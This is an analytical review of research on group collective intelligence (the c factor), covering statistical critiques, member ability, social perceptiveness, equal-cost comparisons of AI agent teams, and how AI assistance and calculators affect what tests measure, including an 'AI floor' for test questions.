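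Differences in effort affect how well a group usually performs, but if collective intelligence means what a group can do at its best, they are irrelevant to it and inflate the factor. Woolley and colleagues defined it in 2010 as a general *ability*, which suggests that it means a group's best. Even if it means usual performance, effort in the laboratory may not be typical, since strangers who make little effort on a laboratory task may work hard at their jobs.

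The last objection is that a group's scores on different tasks can correlate simply because its members' scores do, since the same people do every task. On some tasks, such as typing different pages or solving different word puzzles, the group score is the sum of what the members produce separately. If the researcher randomly assigns people to groups of equal size, the sums on two such tasks will correlate across groups exactly as strongly as the individual scores correlate across people, because adding up $n$ members' scores multiplies the covariance and both variances by $n$. Two tasks that correlate at 0.28 among people will therefore correlate at 0.28 among groups, even if the members never speak to each other.

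Differences in group size can have a similar effect. Five people can type more text and think of more uses for a brick than two can. If size accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on each of two otherwise unrelated tasks, the scores will correlate at 0.20. This could have affected the second study of 2010, which had groups of two to five, but not the first, in which every group had three members.

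Woolley, Kim and Malone deny that members' abilities artificially inflated the correlations, and in the 2010 data the general factor, c, was only weakly related to members' average IQ. But the calculation for nested groups means that a general factor across groups is not, by itself, evidence that anything emerges from members working together.

### Evidence for more than one factor

*Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) reports the clearest failure to find a c factor, in groups that communicated by text chat. Barlow and Dennis describe the experiment in LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*. They first gave four tasks to 91 people working alone and found a general factor that correlated at 0.32 with scores on an established intelligence test. The tasks were brainstorming, choosing among alternatives, negotiating, and a complex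 task that combined all three. When 86 groups of three to five people then did the same tasks, the average correlation between tasks was −0.05.

These results also show that the percentage of variance explained can be a poor sign of a general factor. In Rowe and colleagues' figures, the first component of the three simpler tasks explained 42% of the variance, well within the 30% to 50% range. But the factor was almost identical to brainstorming, with a loading of 1 on that task and loadings of −0.14 and −0.25 on the other two. The average squared loading was 36%, higher than in either 2010 study. Both statistics square the loadings, which removes the minus signs. A researcher has to look at the correlations to see whether groups that were good at one task were also good at the others.

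Barlow and Dennis attributed the lack of a general factor to text chat, where people can't see each other's faces. Engel and colleagues had already tested this explanation with 68 groups, 32 working face to face and 36 by text chat. The first factor explained 49% of the variance face to face and 41% online. With the eight tasks in that analysis, 41% implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.33, higher than in the first study, from 2010. So text chat doesn't prevent a general factor from appearing, and the choice of tasks is a more likely reason for the difference. Barlow and Dennis's groups mostly had to make decisions and reach agreements, while many of Engel and colleagues' tasks had clearly right or wrong answers.

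In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow combined data from 13 studies covering 745 teams. They sorted the tasks into five of McGrath's types and estimated the correlation between each pair of types. The estimates ranged from −0.17 to 0.17 and averaged close to zero. The first factor explained only 17% of the variance, and three factors described the data best: generating ideas, resolving conflicts and executing tasks.

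The near-zero average that Graf and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the original studies. Most of those studies are also in the 2021 review, where only 8 of 171 correlations are negative. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, brainstorming and matrix puzzles correlated at 0.30, yet the pooled estimate for generating ideas and solving problems is −0.17. Graf and colleagues left out correlations between tasks of the same type, which are probably higher, and adjusted the others for whether teams met in person or online. That adjustment may explain much of their near-zero average. They presented these results as work in progress.

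A later comparison led by Valerie Graf-Drasch reached a more specific conclusion. As Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, summarise it, groups show a general factor across well-structured tasks, which have verifiably correct answers, but not across ill-structured ones, which don't. Gimpel and colleagues add a second distinction, between production, which members can do separately, and coordination:

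| | Mostly production | Mostly coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured | Copying a text | Agreeing on a numerical estimate |
| Ill-structured | Brainstorming | Judging a moral dilemma |

They say that every study they know of that found a general factor relied largely on well-structured production tasks. This fits the calculation for nested groups. On such tasks the group score is close to the sum of the members' work, so group scores on different tasks correlate positively because individual scores do. Performance on a coordination task also depends on whether the member with the right idea can persuade the others, which may vary from task to task.

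The loadings partly support this account. Moral reasoning had low loadings in both 2010 studies. In the battery used by Engel and colleagues, copying text loaded at 0.67 and brainstorming at 0.70, but predicting how other people would rate slogans and images loaded at only 0.37. Brainstorming is ill-structured, so its high loading there suggests that how much members work separately matters more than whether the task has a correct answer. Brainstorming's loading of 0.32 in the first 2010 study fits less well, as does the high loading of matrix puzzles, where members have to agree on one answer.

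Barlow and Dennis varied the amount of coordination while keeping the tasks the same. According to Gimpel and colleagues, they had some groups prepare for each task in a way that shifted effort from coordination to production. Among 64 groups without this preparation, only one of the three correlations between tasks was positive. Among 65 groups with it, all three were positive, and the first component explained 46% of the variance. With three tasks, that requires an average correlation of only about 0.19, so the effect isn't large, but it suggests that how a group organises its work can help determine whether a general factor appears.

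### Two factors or three

Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups on five tasks: matrix puzzles, brainstorming, a test of memory and attention for a short film, and two vocabulary tests. Two factors fitted the results better than one, and the researchers relate these to fluid and crystallised intelligence.

When two of five tests measure vocabulary, it isn't surprising if they form their own factor, since vocabulary tests also cluster in batteries given to individuals. There could still be a general factor above that cluster. The 2021 review reports results from Rowe's doctoral thesis with the same number of groups and tasks, and apparently the same data. All ten correlations in those results were positive. The general factor was most closely related to the memory test (a loading of 0.92) and only very weakly related to the two vocabulary tests (0.24 and 0.14).

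Twenty-nine groups are also too few to determine the number of factors with any confidence. If two tasks correlate at 0.30 in a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the same two tasks could look unrelated in one sample and strongly related in another.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, had far more data. Of the models they tried, the one that best explained the results had three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, with a general factor above them. It fitted especially well in groups whose members had had time to get used to working together. Two of the three authors also worked on the 2021 pool, which has the same totals of 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups, so the paper seems to be a new analysis of the same data and not a replication.

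The three-factor result, unlike the single-factor account of 2010, allows a group to be good at remembering and poor at reasoning. But it gives less support to a general factor above the three than it may appear to. Three factors have only three correlations with each other, and the general factor has three loadings that can be adjusted to match them. When all the correlations are positive, the loadings can usually match them exactly, so a model with three correlated factors and no general factor would fit just as well. Researchers would need at least four lower factors for the data to contradict the general factor.

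### Why research teams disagree

The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues found 19 independent samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley or her co-authors helped study 12 of these samples, and the c factor appeared in every one. Other researchers' attempts to find it all failed, either partly or completely.

It looks less stark once one separates the question of whether the tasks correlate from the question of what the correlations mean. The review's figures for the seven independent samples are as follows:

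| Sample | Groups | Positive correlations | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow and Dennis, text chat | 86 | 3 of 6 | 42% |
| Barlow, without preparation | 64 | 1 of 3 | not given |
| Barlow, with preparation | 65 | 3 of 3 | 46% |
| Bates and Gupta, first study | 26 | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Bates and Gupta, second study | 40 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Bates and Gupta, third study | 40 | 10 of 10 | not given |
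| Rowe | 29 | 10 of 10 | 41% |

In five of the seven samples, every correlation was positive (a "positive manifold"). Barlow, alone or with Dennis, tested the other two samples and one of the five. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a general factor but attributed it to the members' own intelligence. The seven samples come from just three research teams, so we can't conclude from them that outsiders in general fail to find the factor.

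The choice of tasks could explain much of what remains. Bates and Gupta used tests known to be closely related to $g$ among individuals, and some of the correlations were very high, such as 0.80 between finding missing letters and a word fluency test. Barlow's tasks came from research on teams, and Rowe and colleagues say there is little evidence that they are reliable as intelligence tests. Unreliable tasks would produce weak correlations even if groups did have a general ability. The scores of the 91 people who worked alone did show a general factor, which suggests they weren't just noise, but the tasks may be less reliable when a group does them.

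Researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which is a weakness. Anyone who already knows which batteries produced a factor can probably find some feature those batteries share. To test the explanation, researchers would need to classify the tasks beforehand and predict which pairs will correlate.

A better description of the tasks would help with this. *The Task Space* places 102 tasks from research on teams in a space with many dimensions, so that researchers can calculate how similar any two are. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, the same researchers also had 1,231 people do 20 tasks alone or in groups of three or six, and the advantage of working in a group varied greatly from task to task. This variation doesn't show whether the same groups do well across tasks, because every group could gain a lot on one task and little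 on another without any change in their ranking. But researchers could use the task space to choose dissimilar tasks for a test battery, rather than several versions of the same one.

An independent team could then give the MIT battery and Barlow's decision and negotiation tasks to the same groups. If c scores from the MIT battery were unrelated to performance on Barlow's tasks, the factor would cover a narrower range of tasks than Woolley and colleagues claimed in 2010. The study would need about 330 groups, or nearly 1,000 people in groups of three, to measure a correlation of 0.27 to within 0.10.

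## Separating a group's ability from its members' ability

Scores on different group tasks may correlate only because they all reflect members' own abilities. A c score therefore counts as a measure of something else only if those abilities do not account for it and it predicts performance on criterion tasks outside the battery better than those abilities do. The second condition is needed because a score made up of random errors would also be unrelated to members' abilities.

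### Opposite results from two research teams

In their 2010 studies, Woolley and colleagues tested each member alone before the group tasks. Members of the 40 three-person groups in one study solved 18 of Raven's advanced matrix puzzles, and members of the 152 groups in the other took the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test that employers use in hiring. Across both studies, a group's c score correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average score and at 0.19 with its highest individual score. A correlation of 0.15 means that the members' average score accounted for about 2% of the variance in c.

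The criterion task in the smaller study was a game of checkers against a computer. In the larger study, groups had half an hour to design and build a house, garage and pool with limited materials. The first two rows below show how each measure correlated with the criterion task, and the last two show each measure's weight in a regression that included both measures.

| | Checkers, 40 groups | Building task, 152 groups |
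|---|---|---|
| c score, correlation | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Average member intelligence, correlation | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| c score, regression weight | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Average member intelligence, regression weight | 0.08 | 0.05 |

(The regression for the building task also controlled for group size, which may be why c's weight there is larger than its correlation.)

In both studies, c was a significant predictor and member intelligence was not, but this doesn't show that the two predictors differ significantly from each other. A standard test for comparing two correlations from the same groups gives p = 0.07 for checkers and p = 0.33 for the building task.

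The c score also had an advantage over the individual tests because it came from the same people working together in the same session. A group that was tired or bored during the battery was probably still tired or bored when it played checkers. The prediction did not depend much on a general factor, since the group's typing score alone correlated at 0.44 with its checkers score.

Bates and Gupta reached the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), which reports three studies with 312 people. The first study had 26 British groups of two to four people, and the other two, in India and Britain, each had 40 groups of three. Each group did five tasks, including matrix puzzles and word problems like those in individual IQ tests. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, a correlation of 0.89.

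The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues gives an average correlation of 0.19 between member IQ and c, excluding Bates and Gupta's studies. The correlations in the five included samples range from −0.05 to 0.34. They average 0.10 in the three samples from Woolley's circle and 0.32 in the two independent samples.

### How measurement hides member ability

Averages vary less than individuals do. IQs have a standard deviation of 15, but the average IQ of three randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of only $15/\sqrt{3}$, or 8.7, because high and low scorers partly cancel out. Random groups therefore differ much less in ability than their members do, while the other influences on a group's score, such as a lucky early decision, may vary as much as they do for a person working alone. If so, a correlation of $r$ between IQ and performance among individuals becomes

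$$r_n = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + n(1 - r^2)}}$$

among groups of $n$ people, even though each IQ point is worth just as much as before.

Woolley and colleagues' building task makes it possible to try this out, because 63 people did it alone. Among them, intelligence correlated at 0.33 with performance, compared with 0.18 for average intelligence among the groups. The groups had about 3.8 members on average, and for groups of that size the formula predicts a fall from 0.33 to 0.18. So the weaker correlation among groups is no evidence that intelligence matters less in a group. (With only 63 people, the 0.33 is itself uncertain, so the exact match is partly luck.)

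This matters for anyone who chooses a team instead of forming it at random. Picking three people with IQs of 115 instead of 100 raises the team's average by 15 points, which is 1.7 standard deviations of the averages of random trios. A study of random trios contains few differences that large.

An average also doesn't show how ability is spread within the group. Rowe and colleagues compare a group with IQs of 114, 115 and 116 to one with 100, 115 and 130. Both average 115, but the second group has an advantage on a puzzle whose solution is obvious once somebody finds it. On a task where everyone must finish their own part, the member with 100 may hold that group back.

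Measurement error weakens correlations further. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without error. If c scores have a reliability of 0.5 and average member IQ has a reliability of 0.7, the observed 0.15 becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7}} = 0.25.$$

The corrected correlation is larger, but still far below 0.89. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation, about 0.29, rises only to 0.49 after the same correction. Both measures would need reliabilities of about 0.17 for measurement error alone to reduce 0.89 to 0.15, and tests that unreliable could hardly have predicted anything.

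The choice of tasks probably explains more of the conflict. Rowe and colleagues object that researchers in many studies give members an IQ test and then give the group a different kind of task, such as typing or planning a shopping trip. A low correlation between members' IQ and the group's score may then only mean that typing is a poor intelligence test. Researchers would need to give members and groups the same kind of task to find out whether a group's score depends only on its members' ability.

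In a 2024 experiment by Rowe and colleagues with 29 groups, members' average IQ correlated at 0.24 with the group's total score on all five tasks, but at 0.69 with its score on matrix puzzles, which were also part of the individual test.

However, mismatched tests can't be the whole explanation. In their smaller study, Woolley and colleagues gave matrix puzzles to both members and groups and still found a correlation of only 0.19 (95% CI −0.13 to 0.47). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this and the 0.69 (95% CI 0.43 to 0.84). Low effort in a few groups, such as the one that scored no better than guessing, might explain it by weakening the link between member ability and group scores.

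### Predicting performance outside the battery

The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues used two meta-analyses to examine how well c and average member IQ predict a group's performance on criterion tasks. Across eight samples with 857 groups, c correlated with performance at 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). Across five samples with 366 groups, average member IQ correlated with it at 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20). On these figures alone, c appears to be the better predictor.

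Older and larger bodies of research give a different figure for member IQ. Three meta-analyses published since 2000, none of which studied the c factor, give an average correlation of 0.28 between member IQ and group performance. That is about the same as the 0.26 for c, with a far narrower confidence interval (0.25 to 0.30).

The 0.06 is low largely because of one sample of 59 student teams, which contributed two of the six correlations, −0.02 and −0.21. One criterion was how fast a team's exam scores improved over six weeks, and the other was the part of that improvement left after removing the members' individual gains, so neither measured the team's level of performance. There is little reason to expect individual IQ to predict the second criterion, which was designed to leave out what individuals contribute. The average of the other four correlations, weighted by the number of groups,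 is 0.15.

The 0.26 for c is no more solid, because it averages correlations that range from −0.15 to 0.58, which is far more variation than chance would explain. The negative correlation comes from the largest sample, 248 teams of players of the video game League of Legends, where the criterion was how much a team improved over six months at noticing and correcting its errors. All the samples except Rowe's also come from Woolley and her colleagues. In Rowe's sample, c correlated at 0.10 with performance on a task in which groups imagine being stranded on the moon and rank 15 items by their value for survival.

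Most of these studies were too small to tell the two predictors apart. If member IQ truly correlates at 0.28 with group performance, a study needs about 98 groups to have an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation. Only four of the 19 samples in the 2021 review are that large. With 40 groups, the chance is 42%. Small studies can also overestimate the correlation. With 40 groups, a positive correlation must be above 0.31 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.26, every significant positive correlation will be too high.

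Students in the 2024 experiment were also asked for their marks on university group assignments, and 30 supplied them. The marks correlated at 0.47 with the score of the student's group in the experiment and at 0.40 with the student's own IQ. Rowe and colleagues treat the 0.47 as evidence that group scores predict real outcomes. But the students had presumably done those assignments with other classmates, not with their group in the laboratory. If so, the correlation can't reflect how well the laboratory group worked together. It more likely reflects something about the student, such as ability or conscientiousness.

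Even if a large study clearly showed that c improved prediction beyond member IQ, c might still measure only member ability. Suppose it did, with a reliability of 0.5, and the IQ test had a reliability of 0.7. If true ability correlated at 0.5 with the criterion, a regression would give the IQ test a weight of 0.32 and c a weight of 0.16. Adding c would improve the prediction only because two imperfect measures of ability predict better than one. In this example, c and member IQ would correlate at 0.59. Woolley's data don't fit it, because the correlation there was 0.15, but Bates and Gupta's might.

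### Social skill and the way a group works

Woolley and colleagues found that groups had higher c scores when members took more equal turns speaking (unequal turn-taking correlated with c at −0.41), did better on a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes (0.26), and included more women (0.23). The share of women seemed to matter mostly because women scored higher on the Eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

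These results led to the popular idea that social skill matters more to a group than intelligence. But the correlation of 0.26 for the Eyes test is only about one standard error higher than the 0.15 for average intelligence. The figure for turn-taking comes from the subset of groups that wore badges to record who was speaking, and its p-value of 0.01 implies there were only about 40 such groups. Equal turns may also be a result of ability, not just a cause, because when all the members understand a problem, they all have something to say about it.

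The Eyes test shows 36 photographs of the area around people's eyes and asks which word best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the test's problems: many healthy adults score near the maximum, answers to different questions are often only weakly correlated, and the test measures vocabulary as well as the perception of emotion. Someone who reads faces well may lose points because they can't tell "aghast" from "apprehensive".

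Engel and colleagues, from the original team, found that the Eyes test predicted c equally well in groups that met face to face and groups that used text chat, where members couldn't see each other's eyes. They take this to mean that the test measures a broader ability to work out what others are thinking. It could also mean that people with good vocabularies do better both on the test and in text chat. The test also isn't clearly separate from intelligence, since average Eyes scores correlated at 0.35 with average IQ among the 29 groups in the 2024 experiment.

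Independent teams have mostly failed to confirm the social explanation. Bates and Gupta found no significant effect of Eyes test scores, equal turn-taking or the share of women, and neither did Rowe and colleagues in 2024. The 2024 result is only partly convincing, because the Eyes test correlated at 0.27 with the group's total score, almost exactly the 2010 figure, and a study with 29 groups would miss a true correlation of that size about seven times in ten. The evidence against turn-taking is stronger, because groups with less equal turns did slightly better (a correlation of 0.19), and the confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.52 excludes the 2010 correlation of −0.41. The share of women correlated at −0.17 with the total score.

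Riedl and colleagues, who include Woolley, had far more groups in their 2021 pool of 22 studies. They concluded that how a group collaborates was the strongest predictor of c, followed by individual skill and then by the group's composition. This gives member ability a larger role than the 2010 paper did. The share of women again seemed to matter through social perceptiveness. It is hard to tell how much good collaboration improves performance, because researchers can observe collaboration only while a group is working, and people may collaborate better when the work is going well.

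A group that coordinates well on many tasks may have good teamwork but nothing like a mind's general intelligence. The 2021 review describes a meta-analysis in which Jeffery LePine and colleagues examined 138 studies and found a general factor in the quality of teamwork. This factor correlated at 0.27 with team performance, almost the same as the 0.26 correlation for c. To show that c is more than a measure of teamwork, researchers would need to measure both in the same groups.

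Blanchard and colleagues chose tasks on which member ability should matter. They gave individuals and pairs parallel versions of the same reasoning test, which avoids the problem of mismatched tests. They also tested the pairs on acquired knowledge and mathematics, and asked people how confident they were in their answers. They expected ability and confidence, but not social sensitivity, to predict how well a pair did. The recipe in their title is equal parts ability and confidence, with "a pinch of social sensitivity".

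Confidence can matter because the more confident person in a pair often gets their way. This helps if that person is usually right, but in earlier work by the same team, deciding together added more errors for overconfident pairs than for other pairs. The result may not carry over to larger groups, where there are more ways to leave someone out of the conversation. It also may not carry over to tasks without a correct answer, because a pair can often check whether a mathematical solution works, whoever suggested it.

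### What a group could do without talking

A group can outscore its members even if they never interact. Michal Kosinski and colleagues had people take a matrix test online and then formed imaginary groups, scoring each group on its most common answer to each puzzle. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of 12 reached 145. Individual errors tend to be spread across the wrong options, so the right answer often gets the most votes.

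A group that beats its average member has not necessarily benefited from working together. In Woolley and colleagues' smaller study, members working alone solved 8.9 matrix puzzles on average, and the best member of each group solved 11.7. Groups working together solved 11.1. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a typical group did better than its average member but slightly worse than its best member would have done alone.

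### Teams of AI agents

Developers now combine copies of a language model, called agents, into teams that debate, divide up the work or post messages on a shared board. A team may write many times as much text as one agent, so its higher score may simply be the result of more computation. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a team with independent agents that together use the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. If a team writes $k$ tokens and one agent working alone writes $c_1$, the team is compared with $n = k/c_1$ independent agents.

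The team then faces three baselines. The easiest is one agent's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of a majority vote among $n$ independent agents. The hardest, pass@n, is the chance that at least one of the $n$ is right. If an agent solves question $x$ with probability $p_x$, and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \text{average of } (1 - p_x)^n \text{ over the questions}.$$

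Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of solving each question, and a team costs as much to run as five agents. If five agents answer independently, at least three will be right 68% of the time, and at least one will be right 99% of the time. A team that scores 65% beats a single agent, but its developer would have gotten a higher score by running five agents separately and taking the majority answer.

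People normally can't use pass@n to choose an answer, because it requires already knowing which one is right. But it sets an upper limit, because no way of choosing among the independent answers can do better. A team that exceeds this limit must have produced right answers that its members would not have found by working separately with the same resources.

He and colleagues tested teams of four copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B model. On GPQA Diamond, every copy saw the whole question. On HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions, each copy had only some of the decisive facts, and the facts common to all four pointed to a wrong answer.

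| Test and method | Team accuracy | Cost in independent agents | pass@n at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, two rounds of debate | 90% | 4.2 | 95% |
| HiddenBench, two rounds of debate | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| HiddenBench, agents organise themselves | 68% | 21.3 | 80% |
| HiddenBench, agents pass on their facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

On GPQA Diamond, debate didn't clearly beat even a single agent. He and colleagues also tested three earlier team methods with a smaller model on six benchmarks where all the agents had the same information, and none beat the majority vote. Messages add little when all agents already have the evidence, and they can do harm because several confident agents may persuade a correct one to change its answer.

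Passing on facts worked far better than debating conclusions. In a debate, agents shared conclusions drawn from incomplete evidence, and others adopted them without learning the facts behind them. When agents could hand over their right to read messages, some teams chose one agent to collect all the facts. That raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the negotiating and waiting used about two thirds of the team's tokens.

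The team's 96% shows that communication helps when information is divided, but not that a team reasons better than its members. When He and colleagues gave independent agents all the facts and the same budget, the agents reached 94%, a difference of about one of the 65 decisions. Nearly all of the team's advantage therefore came from getting the facts to the agents that needed them. The comparison of resource use also somewhat favors teams, because it counts the text that agents write but not the messages they read.

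Training gives better evidence that a group's skill can change separately from its members' skill. He et al. trained a smaller model on messages from its own team discussions, selected by automatic checks instead of an answer key. After one round on tasks that divided the facts among agents, the agents were no more accurate alone than before, but the team's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the tasks that members could already solve alone. On a planning benchmark, three rounds of similar training raised the team from 61% to 94% but also raised a single agent from 42% to 75%, so the members had improved as well.

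None of this shows that AI teams have a c factor, because the equal-cost comparison is made on one task at a time. Finding a c factor would require many teams that differ from each other, and a team of four copies of one model has only one kind of member.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much looser group, MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million accounts, where no agent has to answer any other. Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The discussion under the post reached the right answer for 0.14% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, scored 7.0% and 15.7%.

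Li and colleagues describe this as a stark absence of collective intelligence, but 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 posts with comments, the discussions reached three right answers, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference too small to mean much. Most of the easier tasks also went unanswered. Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary numbers scattered over several comments, and 93 got no reply from other agents. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were right. When they asked agents only to continue a count, 35 of 50 posts got no response, and 6 of the 17 comments on the others gave the correct next number.

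The low score therefore mainly reflects how rarely agents on MoltBook reply to each other. To find out whether discussion helps the agents that do reply, an experimenter would have to recruit a fixed number of agents for each question and compare their joint answer with a vote among the same number of agents working alone.

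## Testing people who may use calculators, books or AI

When a person takes a test with an AI assistant, the score reflects their joint performance, but the tester usually wants to measure only one of them. Suppose an employer is hiring someone to summarise insurance claims. The employer could test how well an applicant summarises a claim unaided, how much she improves on what the AI would have written alone, or how good the finished summary is. These tests can rank applicants differently, because a poor writer may be very good at catching the AI's mistakes. And if the AI's summaries are usually fine, even applicants who never read the claim will usually hand in a fine summary.

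### Effects with a tool and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. The first are changes in what a person can do while using the technology, and the second are changes in what the person can do later without it. A pupil who uses a calculator all year may solve harder problems with it, and may end the year better or worse at arithmetic on paper. Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology.

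Testing people while they use a tool shows how it affects their performance at the time. An unaided test measures what they can do alone, but it shows the effects of having used the tool only if the tester compares people who have used it with similar people who haven't. *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes* reports such a comparison for books. Students took practice tests either with or without their materials, and 51 of them later sat the same module exam. On nine questions related to the practice material, those who had practised without books got 61% right and those who had practised with them got 48%. On 21 unrelated questions, the two groups did not differ significantly. The numbers of students and related questions were small, but a tester who saw only the open-book practice scores could not have predicted the difference.

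The choice between these measures also determines what counts as a distortion. If the construct is the applicant's own skill, copying a good answer from an AI adds what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance to the scores, but if the employer cares only about the finished summary, copying does not distort them.

### What testers did about books and calculators

The evidence is mixed on whether students score higher when they may use a book. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* and found that scores tended to be higher in closed-book exams, particularly when students had prepared more for them. A later meta-analysis, *STEM exam performance*, found the opposite, with open-book marks 5.91 higher on average (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 9.04). Allowing a book changes how students study as well as what they can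 look up, so the difference in marks reflects both. Examiners adapted by asking students to apply facts instead of stating them.

The SAT, an American college admission test, first allowed calculators in 1994. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 SAT questions to students from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. Calculators made some questions easier, had no effect on others, and made some harder, perhaps because a student who starts pressing keys can miss a shortcut. Students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests gained more than the rest, so scores depended partly on practice with the tool.

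A calculator can also change what a question measures. Asking whether 7 is larger than the square root of 50 tests a student's feel for numbers, but a student with a square root key can just calculate the answer. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, identified SAT questions that had become unsuitable for this reason. They also found that calculators can disrupt comparisons of scores across years, because testers link a new version of a test to an old one through shared questions, and the link fails if one group answers those questions with calculators and the other without.

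The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what pupils know, sorts its mathematics questions by how much they depend on a calculator. According to NCES's *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?*, a calculator-inactive question neither requires nor suggests a calculator, a neutral question can be solved without one though some pupils may choose to use it, and an active question is very hard to solve without one. About two thirds of the assessment allows no calculator, so it measures pupils' ability with and without one in separate sections.

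The quality of the tool can also affect scores. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* found that calculators substantially improved performance on only 3 of 40 calculus exam questions, but students whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives outscored those with simpler ones. The questions were also more reliable for students without calculators.

The SAT now allows calculators on its whole mathematics section, as College Board's *Digital SAT Brings Student-Friendly Changes* announced. But since August 2025 students may no longer bring one that does symbolic algebra, according to Texas Instruments, which makes many of the calculators students use. A calculator that solves the equation does what the question was testing, rather than just saving the student some routine multiplication. The ban works because other calculators do arithmetic without symbolic algebra.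 An AI assistant can do both, and can also decide which of them the question needs.

### The AI floor

A test of how well people work with AI can't ban it, so the tester has to ask how well a candidate would do by leaving everything to the AI. Peh and colleagues call this the question's AI floor, $c$. They define it as the chance of passing the question with the most successful strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested. The obvious strategy of this kind is to paste the task into the assistant and send back its reply unread.

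Suppose that a person of a given ability has a chance $F$ of being able to do the human part of the task, and passes if so. Otherwise the person falls back on the cheap strategy and passes with probability $c$. The chance of passing is then

$$P = F + (1-F)c = c + (1-c)F.$$

This formula has the same form as the one for a model that remembers some of the answers, with copying in place of memory. Psychometricians have long used the equation for multiple-choice questions, where $c$ is roughly the chance of a lucky guess, or about 0.25 with four options. When people can copy answers from an AI, $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

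A high floor raises everybody's score, which a tester could correct by moving the pass mark. The greater cost is in information, the measure of how precisely a question locates a person's ability. If $P'$ is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability, the information is

$$I = \frac{(P')^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

A question is more informative when the chance of passing rises steeply with ability, and less informative when luck makes the result vary a lot. The floor flattens the rise to $P' = (1-c)F'$, and the chance of failing becomes $1-P = (1-c)(1-F)$. Substituting both gives

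$$I = \frac{(1-c)^2(F')^2}{P(1-c)(1-F)} = \frac{(1-c)F}{P} \times \frac{(F')^2}{F(1-F)}.$$

The last fraction is the question's information without a floor. Since $(1-c)F$ equals $P - c$, the floor multiplies that information by $1 - c/P$.

If a question has a floor of 0.6 and people have an even chance of doing the human part, they pass with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The question then keeps 1 − 0.6/0.8, or a quarter, of its information. Out of 100 such people, 80 pass, but 60 would have passed if all of them had copied, so only 20 of the 80 passes depend on anyone's skill. Information adds up over questions, so the tester needs about four times as many questions for the same precision.

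People with little skill lose the most, as the remaining share of information shows:

| AI floor | 20% can do the human part | 50% can | 90% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% | 9% |

At a floor of 0.9, a test would need about 19 times as many questions for people in the middle column and nearly 50 times as many for people in the first column.

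In the model, anyone who can do the human part passes. In practice, people sometimes overrule an AI that was right, and those who do this often enough will pass less often than someone who copies its answers. Peh and colleagues accept that candidates will mix strategies and sometimes fail tasks they could have done.

Testers can estimate the floor before any candidate sees the question, whereas they estimate a guessing rate from candidates' answers. The tester gives the task to the AI repeatedly and marks the replies. Even if the AI fails five times out of five, the floor could still be as high as 0.45 (at 95% confidence), because an AI that passes 45% of the time fails five in a row about once in twenty. Showing that the floor is below 0.10 takes 29 runs, all of them failures. A new version of the AI requires new runs, for much the same reason that Dorans and Lawrence wanted the shared SAT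 questions answered under the same conditions.

### Trying to beat the copier

Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of this kind, the SIAA Standard. In late October 2026 they made about 700 runs of low-effort strategies on draft questions, using one current commercial model. Many ordinary ways of making a task hard did not make it harder for the model. When two figures in the materials conflicted, the model detected the conflict in all ten runs. It corrected all the errors planted in a draft when it also had the source, followed the rules in the materials, and got a multi-step calculation right. When facts were hidden behind a button, anyone copying the task into the model only had to paste those facts as well.

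When the model did fail, it was often because it tended to leave a fault in its work that a careful person would remove. Such tendencies are an unreliable basis for a test. On one question, the model showed the fault in 9 of 10 runs, but in only 4 of 10 after the designers added six facts that made no difference to the human task.

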